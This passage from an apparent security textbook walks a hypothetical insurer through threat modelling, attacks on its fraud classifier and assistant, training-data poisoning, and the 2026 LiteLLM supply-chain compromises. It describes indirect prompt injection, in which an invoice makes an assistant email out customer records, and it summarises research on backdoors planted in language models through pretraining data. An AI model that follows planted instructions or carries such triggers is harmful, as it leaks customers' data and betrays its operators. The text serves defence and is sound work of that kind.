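Companies often recover quickly from a breach, while their customers bear much of the harm. Molitor, in *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, studied a hospitality breach that exposed more than 380 million customer records, and found that revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. Kamiya and colleagues found that the average company in their study lost 1.1 per cent of its market value after a breach of customers' personal data. Akey and colleagues found a longer-lasting loss for shareholders,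 with lower valuations for up to five years. Still, Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, argue that the mismatch between harm to customers and harm to the company may lead firms to spend too little on security.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much a company underspends when it ignores harm to customers. If a breach also costs customers an average of $1 for each of the insurer's 10 million records, in time, worry or fraud, the total loss rises to $14.99 million. The best security budget then rises from $216,000 to about $448,000, so the amount that is best for the insurer alone is less than half of what is best when customers' losses are included. Fines and compensation, like those Equifax agreed to pay, can close part of that gap by making the company pay for harm to others.

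## Listing and ranking the threats to an application

The insurer could spend its $216,000 budget on faster patching, a second login factor or tests of the fraud classifier, and each would stop different attackers. Security engineers choose between such options by threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, and which attacks to deal with first.

### From a drawing to a list of attacks

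The team begins by drawing a diagram of where data goes. The insurer needs to trace a claim from the web form to next month's classifier, and a customer's question from the assistant to the inference provider and back. The diagram should also include logs and backups, which people tend to forget.

Next the team marks the trust boundaries. These include the web form, the logins of staff and repair firms, the download of outside software onto the training machines, and the point where the language model's reply reaches the application. The last is easy to miss because the reply comes from the insurer's own assistant. But a stranger's invoice may have influenced the reply, so the application should treat any request in it to send email as no more trustworthy than the invoice.

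A checklist helps at each boundary. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for securing machine learning from design to monitoring, uses one called STRIDE, after the initials of six kinds of threat. At the claim form, an attacker could file a claim in another customer's name (spoofing), alter an invoice (tampering) or later deny having sent it (repudiation). A badly built form might show the attacker other people's claims (information disclosure). The attacker might also shut the form down with a flood of uploads (denial of service), or use a flaw like the one at Equifax to run commands on the server (elevation of privilege).

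The team then lists what is worth attacking: the 10 million records, the model file, the stored keys, the computing power, the claim payments and the assistant's ability to send email. It also lists the likely attackers. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) describes attackers by their goals, their knowledge of the model and what they can change. A dishonest claimant wants a payment, sees only whether he got it, and can change only his own claim. A password thief wants records to sell and needs no knowledge of the model. A dishonest data scientist may know the weights and be able to edit the training data.

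With these lists, the team can write each attack as a path from entry to harm. For example, a repair firm hides an instruction in an invoice, a customer uploads the invoice and asks the assistant about it, the assistant opens another customer's policy record, and the email tool sends that record to the firm. Writing out the steps shows where the insurer could block the attack. Here, it can stop the assistant from opening other customers' records, even though it may never catch every hidden instruction.

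The last steps are to rank the paths by likelihood and damage, and to give each one an owner and a control. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate because the insurer has no record of attacks on its own models.

### Catalogues of known attacks

A team that lists threats only from memory will miss some. For attacks on the model itself, the most useful checklist is NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It separates predictive systems, such as the classifier, from generative ones, such as the assistant, and groups attacks by the attacker's goal.

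Some of the attacks damage the model's decisions. Poisoning means changing training data so the model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as the name of a particular repair firm. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model instead of the data. Evasion means altering an input so a trained model misjudges it. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model consume as much time or power as possible.

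Other attacks take information from a model. Model extraction copies all or part of the model by querying it, and membership inference determines whether a given record was in its training data. Reconstruction recovers the contents of training records, and property inference reveals a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of claims that came from one city.

For generative systems, the main addition is prompt injection. The attacker may type instructions to the model directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plant them in a document the model will read, such as the repair firm's invoice. NIST also lists extraction of the developer's hidden instructions, attacks on resources connected to the model, and misuse, which means getting the model to do something its provider forbids. It lists supply chain attacks for both kinds of system, because an attacker can tamper with a model before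 the insurer obtains it.

The March 2025 edition of the report by Vassilev and colleagues was still current a year later. NIST has posted a notice of an error on page x, which contains the index of attacks on predictive systems, and plans to correct it in a later version.

NIST's taxonomy lists the attacks but does not rank them. MITRE's ATLAS adds some information about whether anyone has used them. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary networks, and based it on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. The September 2025 release contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). That release also began to grade the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means an attacker has used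 it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) describes how readers can now filter ATLAS by these grades. The grades suit the insurer's purpose well, but one real incident is enough for the top grade, "realized", so that grade does not mean an attack is common. MITRE now releases a new version every month, so a later one has probably replaced 2026.05, which CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* listed as current in June 2026.

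The third catalogue is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP (2026). It covers applications built on language models, so it helps with the assistant but hardly at all with the classifier. The August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. "Excessive agency" (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs) rose from sixth to third. OWASP has had a separate list for agents since December 2025, and the insurer should use both lists because its assistant can send email.

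A vote of practitioners counted for three-quarters of the OWASP ranking of LLM threats, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The other quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The results differed sharply in places. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, where a model gives a wrong answer that someone or something acts on, ranked near the top by incidents but near the bottom in the vote.

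Neither source measures how often attacks happen. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws that people have reported, whether or not an attacker used them, and a model can misinform a customer without being attacked.

### What attackers did to decoys

Honeypots give more direct evidence. A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks like a real service but has no real users, so anyone who connects to it is at least exploring it. Two security companies have published results from honeypots that imitate AI software.

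GreyNoise ran decoys that imitated Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machines. The decoys recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 (88 per cent) of them in eleven days from 28 December. They tried at least 73 model endpoints, the addresses where a server accepts requests for a model, and sent harmless text, most often "hi" but also a question about how many states there are in the United States.

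GreyNoise thinks a professional attacker was looking for badly configured gateways that would give access to paid models. The same two addresses had a history of trying to exploit more than 200 known software flaws, which supports this view. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported the same question in the logs of a separate honeypot. He thought the sender was looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit. Either way, an open gateway could leave the insurer paying for a stranger's queries.

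The second campaign tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers, which would have confirmed that a flaw could be exploited. It came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, and GreyNoise judged that security researchers or bug bounty hunters probably ran it. The figure of 91,403 therefore shows that strangers find exposed AI servers quickly, but it is a poor measure of how many criminals are attacking them.

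Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, describes more serious intrusions. Wiz's decoys imitated a wider range of products, including the LiteLLM gateway, the Chroma database and tools for building agents such as Flowise and Langflow. One flaw in LiteLLM gave access to anyone who sent any token, even a single letter. Attackers used another to run a program that mined cryptocurrency and then reported a successful connection test, so that nothing looked wrong.

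Some attackers clearly knew the software. LiteLLM's master key, which controls the whole gateway, was not stored in a file, so they read it from the running program's memory. They also tried the default master key, which some owners never change, and asked the model behind the gateway for its name. Wiz believes this helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, run their own queries or move on.

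Wiz also reports prompt injection against several agent tools. The attackers apparently told an agent to run a command that would contact a server they controlled. They could then tell from the connection that the agent had obeyed, even though they could not see its answer. Wiz inferred the prompts from the commands that ran and from published attack methods, without capturing the prompts, so this evidence is weaker than its record of the stolen keys.

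These decoys cannot record every kind of attack. They pay no claims, so a dishonest policyholder has no reason to target them. They are not retrained on customers' records, so attackers cannot slowly poison them. A thief with a stolen staff password would go straight to the real database, and a careful intruder may recognise a decoy and leave. Wiz gives no session counts, so its findings show what attackers try but not how often. Both companies also sell protection against such attacks. The results give the insurer strong evidence about threats to an exposed gateway, but almost none about threats to the fraud classifier.

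### Do real attackers use the methods in research papers?

Researchers have published many ways to fool a classifier, and there is a long-running dispute over how much they matter in practice. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the sceptical case that real attackers get past machine learning with much simpler tactics. A gradient shows how a model's score would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and calculating it exactly requires the model's weights. The paper's examples include phishing websites that evaded an image-based detector with simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company logo.

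*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, compares the six attacks that researchers study most with how 271 practitioners said their companies used AI. All six attacks could apply to at least some of the companies, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information that companies rarely give to outsiders. Appel, reviewing this literature, adds that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

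The insurer's claimants fit the sceptics' description. They never see the score of 0.12, only a payment or a visit from an investigator, and they have to file a claim for each experiment. Nobody can test thousands of versions of a burst-pipe claim without a stolen copy of the model.

People usually reply that attacks on models go unnoticed, as a well-worded false claim would at the insurer. Many practitioners also would not know what to look for. Appel cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24 per cent of practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about. If such people report few attacks in a survey, that does not show that attacks are rare.

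OWASP makes a different argument about prompt injection. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it says companies work hard to block these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases and the count "understates the risk". That may be right, but it is difficult to test, because there would also be few recorded incidents if criminals seldom tried the attack.

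The newer evidence supports the sceptics' view of attackers' methods. The intruders Wiz describes used default keys and faulty login checks, and even the prompt injection in its account needs no mathematics. But simple methods can still do damage. The insurer should rank evasion that depends on the model's weights low, and evasion by trial and error much higher, because any repeat claimant can attempt it.

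The insurer can also estimate how much fraud it is missing by sending a random sample of passed claims to investigators. If they check 300 and find no fraud, the insurer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of passed claims are fraudulent. If they do find fraud, the insurer will know how much it could gain from a better classifier, but not whether the claimants had studied the current one or were merely lucky.

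### The insurer's ranking

The insurer scores each threat's likelihood and damage from 1 to 3. A likelihood of 1 means that the attack is known mainly from research or that the people who usually carry it out would have little interest in an insurer, 2 means that there are documented cases or good reason to expect them, and 3 means that attackers do it routinely. Damage includes customers' losses, and scores 1 for tens of thousands of dollars, 2 for hundreds of thousands, and 3 for millions or the exposure of many customers' records.

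The team multiplies the two scores and breaks ties by damage. All the scores apply to the system as first built, when the assistant can open any policy record.

| Path from entry to harm | Likelihood | Damage | Score | Owner | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in with a stolen staff or supplier password and copies the claims database | 3 | 3 | 9 | Head of IT | Multi-factor authentication on every account |
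| An outsider uses an unpatched flaw in the web form to reach the database | 3 | 3 | 9 | Software engineer | An inventory of software, with a check that each patch is installed |
| An outsider finds the gateway online, takes its keys and reads conversations | 3 | 3 | 9 | Platform engineer | No access from the public internet, and no default keys |
| An invoice with hidden instructions makes the assistant email out other customers' records | 2 | 3 | 6 | Assistant's product manager | Access only to the current customer's policy, and email only to the address on file |
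| A tampered software package runs on the training machines and sends out the records | 2 | 3 | 6 | Machine learning engineer | Fixed, checked versions and restricted outgoing traffic |
| A claimant learns by trial and error how to word claims that the classifier passes | 3 | 2 | 6 | Head of fraud investigation | Random investigation of passed claims |
| An intruder in the release pipeline swaps the classifier for one that favours a repair firm | 1 | 3 | 3 | Release engineer | Signed model files, checked before use |
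| A fraud ring files harmless claims for months so that retraining teaches the classifier to trust its repair firm | 1 | 2 | 2 | Data engineer | Monthly comparison of claims and scores by repair firm |
| Strangers use the assistant as a free chatbot and run up the provider's bill | 2 | 1 | 2 | Platform engineer | A spending cap for each customer |
| Someone queries the classifier to copy it or to learn whose claims trained it | 1 | 1 | 1 | Data scientist | Scores kept from claimants |

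The evidence is strongest for the top three paths, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning. It comes from the Snowflake thefts for stolen passwords, the Equifax breach for unpatched flaws, and Wiz's decoys for exposed gateways. The score for trial and error depends more on judgment, because a successful attempt leaves no trace. Trial and error does less damage because each success costs the insurer one claim. About 830 fraudulent claims at $6,000 each would match the $4.99 million breach used to set the budget.

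The release pipeline scores only 1 for likelihood despite the SolarWinds case. Russian intelligence had strong reasons to attack a supplier to government agencies, but few of those reasons apply to a company that insures kitchens. This reasoning doesn't apply to software packages, because an attacker who tampers with a popular one reaches everyone who installs it.

These scores only rank the threats. A threat that scores 9 isn't nine times as bad as one that scores 1, and a colleague could reasonably move several rows by a place or two. The insurer should record the reason for each score so that someone can revise the score when better evidence is available.

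Each row has one owner because shared responsibility fails easily, as it did with Equifax's patch order. The table in Zhang and colleagues divides security work among eight roles, from business managers to data engineers. A smaller company may have to give several of these roles to one person.

The insurer should also consider how much work each fix takes, rather than fund fixes in the table's order. Restricting the assistant to the current customer's policy and address would probably take a few days. The assistant would be just as easy to fool, but the damage would fall from 3 to 1 and the score from 6 to 2. The insurer should do that before starting a long project to replace its login system. If it later lets the assistant approve payments, the product manager will need to redraw the data flows and score the threat again before release.

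## Protecting training data from tampering

A fraud ring could poison the insurer's model by filing harmless claims to influence retraining. This threat scored only 2 in the insurer's ranking, but it still deserves some of the budget because it could go unnoticed for years, and because most of the controls are cheap and also catch honest mistakes.

### What poisoning does and where it gets in

The classifier would get worse at everything if someone sent thousands of nonsense claims through the web form. The same would happen if an intruder in the claims database scrambled the labels, the entries that record whether each past claim was fraudulent. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) calls this error-generic poisoning. It usually takes a lot of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained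 language models on text with different shares of corrupted material. They measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and found that the damage on clean text roughly followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ *C* × (poisoned share)^*a*

The values of *C* and *a* changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the data than researchers who plant hidden triggers do, because they wanted to measure overall damage. An ordinary accuracy test would probably detect such damage.

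A fraudster usually has a narrower goal, such as making the classifier pass claims from one repair firm while it still catches other people's fraud. The fraud ring's harmless claims would serve this purpose. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, puts attacks like this in a separate category. Every label is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

Attackers can also tamper with training data by abusing the process for correcting labels. When a claimant successfully appeals against a finding of fraud, the insurer changes the claim's label to "genuine", and a dishonest investigator could make the same change without an appeal. Fraudulent claims that the classifier misses also add false "genuine" labels to the data.

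The hidden trigger for a backdoor in the fraud classifier might be an unusual combination of entries on the claim form. To plant the backdoor, an attacker would need training records that combine those entries with signs of fraud and the label "genuine". A customer can submit claims with these entries, but each claim gets that label only if it passes the classifier. Someone who can edit the database can add the entries and set the labels directly in an afternoon.

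*Curie* (2016) describes how an attacker can exploit regular retraining by slipping crafted data into the next batch. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) adds that an attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule has to insert the data repeatedly and avoid detection each time. The insurer should therefore keep its schedule private, although an attacker could easily guess a monthly one.

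### How much bad data an attacker needs

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could alter training data, which most early research had assumed was possible. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve different pictures to people who download the dataset later. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. They also estimated that someone who edited Wikipedia just before its scheduled snapshots could get changes into the saved copies of 6.5 per cent of articles, even if editors soon reversed the edits. They altered no data themselves, and found no sign in two image datasets that anyone had used the expired-domain method.

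*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to comments on public web pages. The researchers simulated posting comments, then collecting the pages and filtering the text as a model developer would. About 0.13 per cent of attempts would reach the training data. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

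The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

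The researchers gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. In fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

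Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a few simple behaviours and that more complicated ones may need more data. They also did not test whether the triggers would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of today's largest models to steal data.

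In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the early training of models with up to 4 billion weights, used only clean data for the later stages, and turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When 0.1 per cent of the early training text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent, and when they cut the poison to 2,500 documents it fell to 1.4 per cent in a single training run. Triggers can therefore survive clean later training, but teaching a model a harmful action seems to take far more than 250 documents.

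Studies disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, whereas Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less of it after later training. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) disagree with Souly and colleagues about fine-tuning. Their attack gives a model a hidden liking for a person or country. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number.

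None of these experiments used a classifier like the insurer's, which learns from rows of numbers, so 250 is only a working figure for it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) comes closer because it studies regression models, which predict a number, such as the cost of a repair. It reports that attacks designed to avoid detection got past existing defences, and that a new filter reduced but did not eliminate the damage. The insurer cannot inspect any of the text that trained its assistant's language model, so it has to limit what the assistant can do.

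### What a random check can find

Suppose that 250 of the insurer's 10 million records are bad, or 0.0025 per cent. If a reviewer checks *n* records at random and recognises every bad one, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000025)^*n*

A reviewer who checks 1,000 records has about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250 tampered records. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the reviewer would have to check about 120,000 records before every monthly retraining. At a minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. The reviewer would find only about three of the 250 on average, though even one could lead investigators to the rest.

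Reviewers will also miss some of the bad records they check. Draganov and colleagues told a language model exactly how their attack worked and asked it to pick out the poisoned examples. It flagged fewer than 6 per cent of them. A reviewer who recognised 6 per cent of bad claims would need to check nearly 2 million records for the same 95 per cent chance.

Random checks are much better at finding widespread damage. If a random sample of 1,000 records contains no bad ones, the insurer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the whole set are bad. That rules out a faulty import program that has garbled one record in fifty. But 0.3 per cent is 30,000 records, more than a hundred times as many as the attack in this example involves.

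Checking only new records improves the odds of finding a bad one. If 200,000 claims arrive in a month and all 250 bad ones are among them, a check of 1,000 has a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a check of 2,400 has a 95 per cent chance. If an attacker spread the bad claims evenly over ten months, a check of 1,000 would have only about a 12 per cent chance in any one month.

### Controls for the monthly retraining

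The insurer should first store the provenance of each record, meaning who submitted it, when and by what route, and who set or changed its label. An engineer who suspects a repair firm can then find all the firm's records and retrain the model without them. Hu et al. and Draganov et al. both recommend tracking where data comes from, because inspecting the data is unreliable. Provenance does not show whether a claim is honest, since a fraudulent claim can have an accurate record of who filed it. Recording provenance mostly takes engineering time, and the insurer probably can't reconstruct the history of its oldest records.

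The next control is to restrict who can write to the training data and to log every change. The claims system has to add records and investigators have to set labels, but data scientists and the training job only need to read the data. Read-only access would stop a thief with a data scientist's password from editing records. A second person should approve any change from "fraud" to "genuine". If investigators make 500 such changes a month and each approval takes five minutes, the approvals will take about 42 hours of staff time a month. The log would help to expose a dishonest investigator, and it belongs on a separate system so that an intruder who can alter claims can't also erase the evidence. These controls don't stop customers from filing misleading claims through the web form.

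Once the month's dataset is approved, the insurer should calculate its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one label changes, and store it separately. The training machines recalculate the hash and start training only if it matches the original. This catches any change made after approval, including one made on the rented machines before training starts, but it doesn't detect earlier poisoning.

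Hashing the insurer's own files takes little computing time, though every legitimate correction requires a new version. Hashing works less well for data that the insurer downloads repeatedly from outside, because even resizing an image changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes for image datasets, but when they checked 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

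The insurer can limit the influence of any one source of customer submissions, for example by using no more than 100 training records from each repair firm. Because researchers disagree about whether the number or the share of bad records matters more, it should also limit each firm's share within each type of claim. A hundred records are a tiny share of 10 million but half of a rare claim type with 200 examples. A fraud ring with three firms could still contribute 300 records. The 100-record limit would also discard thousands of honest claims from large repairers, which might make the classifier less accurate for their customers.

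A waiting period before new claims enter the training set would give investigators time to correct false labels. Carlini and colleagues estimated that on Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would let editors reverse 90 per cent of malicious edits in time, up from 50 per cent. But the delay would also make the insurer slower to learn about new kinds of fraud.

After training, the insurer should compare the new classifier with the last one on a protected test set, a collection of thoroughly investigated claims that never enters training and that few people can change. It should compare results by firm and region as well as overall, because errors confined to a small group barely affect overall accuracy. If one repair firm accounts for 20 of 5,000 test claims, the classifier could get all 20 wrong and lose only 0.4 percentage points. The insurer should also list the claims that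 have crossed the 0.7 threshold since last month. A person should review these results before release, as in the approval process that Patel and colleagues describe. Slow poisoning may change little from month to month, so it is also worth comparing the new classifier with one from a year ago.

A test set will almost certainly miss a hidden trigger, because none of its claims will contain the pattern. At the largest model size in experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks and clean ones 58.3 per cent. Maintaining the test set mainly takes investigators' time, since they have to keep adding recent claims as fraud changes.

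Finally, the insurer should keep earlier versions of the classifier, its training data and the training code, so it can go back to a version it trusts. This doesn't detect tampering, but it could cut the time a bad classifier stays in use from weeks to minutes. It fails if the poisoning began before the oldest saved version. The older classifier will also miss recent kinds of fraud. Old datasets take up storage and may contain records that customers have asked the insurer to delete.

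Going back to an earlier classifier is only a temporary fix. The insurer retrains from scratch, so next month's classifier will learn from the bad records again if they are still in the database. Once an engineer has used the provenance records to find and remove the bad ones, retraining should produce a classifier without the trigger.

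## Checking software packages, model files and the release process

Clean claims data won't protect the insurer if the program that reads it is malicious. The training job and the model gateway both depend on outside software packages. Most come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of Python code. Installing one package often also installs dozens of others that it needs, called its dependencies.

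A tampered package scored 6 in the insurer's ranking of threats. Attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a model gateway, twice in 2026, and we can tell from the company's reports which controls would have helped. In this section, we assume that the insurer's gateway runs on LiteLLM.

### March 2026: the tampered scanner

The first attack began at another company, Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a free tool that checks software for known flaws. Many developers run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version of their own software. According to the security company Trend Micro, someone exploited a badly configured job in Trivy's build system in late February and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. It didn't replace them all at once, and it later said the attackers might have seen some of the new ones.

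On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags in the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build system. (BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports 75 of 76.) A version tag is a label for one state of the code, and whoever controls the project can point it at different code. Developers who requested an old version they trusted therefore got TeamPCP's malicious code, which collected credentials from the machines it ran on.

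LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline. In its *Security Update* (2026), the company says it believes the attackers obtained credentials for publishing its packages this way. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's build process. The source code on GitHub was unchanged.

Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM.

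A bug in that startup file exposed malware that might otherwise have stayed online for longer. The file launched a second copy of Python, which ran the startup file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon traced the freeze on his machine to the new package and published what he found.

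Published accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while others say two or three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) may partly explain the difference, as it says that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes but that they were not deleted until 16:00. The company told anyone who had installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. The insurer should use that longer window too, because an unnecessary check does much less harm than a missed infection.

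Reported counts of the victims are similar. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, and that another firm, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives "more than 2,500". One company can own several domains, so the number of domains may differ from the number of organisations. None of these figures measures how many of the stolen credentials were used.

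Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle containing the program and everything it needs to run, were not affected. LiteLLM had fixed the exact version of each dependency in the image, so the malicious packages never got into it.

The company stopped releasing new versions, hired Mandiant to investigate and built a new pipeline, which produced its first release on 30 March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the protections in place by October. Releases went through a private repository, Docker tags could no longer be moved to a different image, and the pipeline signed the images. Only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish.

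### October 2026: a malicious release with a valid signature

The second attack got past all of this. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into one of the company's public repositories. The key controlled an experimental platform where LiteLLM ran coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

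An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform held a token that let the agents propose code changes on GitHub. Proposing changes requires few permissions, but this token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that owner's permissions. Two-factor authentication did not help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed the second check and doesn't repeat the check before sensitive actions.

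The attacker then added automated jobs to LiteLLM's internal repositories to copy out any credentials in the build system, and obtained the tokens of two more engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found that such jobs had run 11 days before the malicious release, which matches the date the company gave.

With three people's tokens, the attacker could propose a change as one engineer and approve it as another. The attacker first tried to change the repository that controls releases so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. That repository had strict approval rules, and the attempt failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the rules and pushed the change through.

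A release normally needed one engineer to start it and the account tied to the office device to approve it. LiteLLM was sending out fixes more often than usual that week, so it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers release a version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this might have left more conspicuous entries in the audit log.

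The day after the release, Help Net Security reported that LiteLLM at first suspected the attacker had got in through a recently patched flaw and taken the tokens from log files. Jensen and Wang corrected this a day later. A customer who acted on the early account would have cleaned up logs instead of looking for old keys that still worked.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Several security firms spotted it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. The package stayed on PyPI until about 13:20. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

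Wiz estimated that the malicious package was downloaded about 49,000 times in that period, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Many of those downloads would have been repeats by automated systems, so the number of victims is lower. LiteLLM usually gets about 23 million downloads a week, or about 240,000 in the time the malicious package was available. If that morning was typical, only about one download in five was of the malicious version. Most of the others probably came from projects that had pinned an older version.

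The malware again ran whenever Python started, so even the usual command for checking the installed LiteLLM version would set it off. It also tried to read the keys stored in the gateway's database. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, the attacker began testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud keys could access, so an insurer that waited until the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late.

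### Fixed versions, hashes and waiting

The simplest protection is to fix, or "pin", the exact version of each package. Installing LiteLLM without specifying a version downloads the newest one, which on 21 October was malicious. Indirect dependencies need to be pinned too. In March, LiteLLM warned that some people had received the malicious version through another tool that depended on LiteLLM without pinning its version. A lock file solves this by listing the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies.

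A version number is not always enough, as Trivy's moved tags showed. The insurer should also record each file's hash, the fingerprint it already uses for its training data, and have the installer refuse any file that doesn't match. The equivalent for a Docker image is its digest. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends pinning by digest and avoiding the "latest" tag in production. In October, "latest" was one of the tags that pointed to the malicious image.

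Checking a file's hash confirms only that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If an engineer had adopted version 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October and recorded its hash, the malware in it would have passed the check and been installed on every machine.

A waiting period deals with that problem. Both sets of malicious packages were gone within a day, so an insurer that installed only packages at least a day old would have avoided them. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that the Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security withholds new PyPI releases from its customers for three days and says no customer was harmed in October. The firm is describing its own product, but the timing makes the claim plausible. Waiting works only when someone else finds the problem first, so it would not have helped against the SolarWinds update, which nobody detected for about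 nine months.

Waiting to upgrade also delays security fixes. An insurer that stayed on LiteLLM 1.82.6, the last clean version before the March attack, would have kept a serious SQL injection flaw in how the gateway checks keys, which was fixed in version 1.83.7. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made such delays more dangerous, because attackers can use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The company has since opened a private registry, where it plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws before making them public. The insurer therefore needs to hold back ordinary upgrades but install urgent fixes quickly, after inspecting them more closely.

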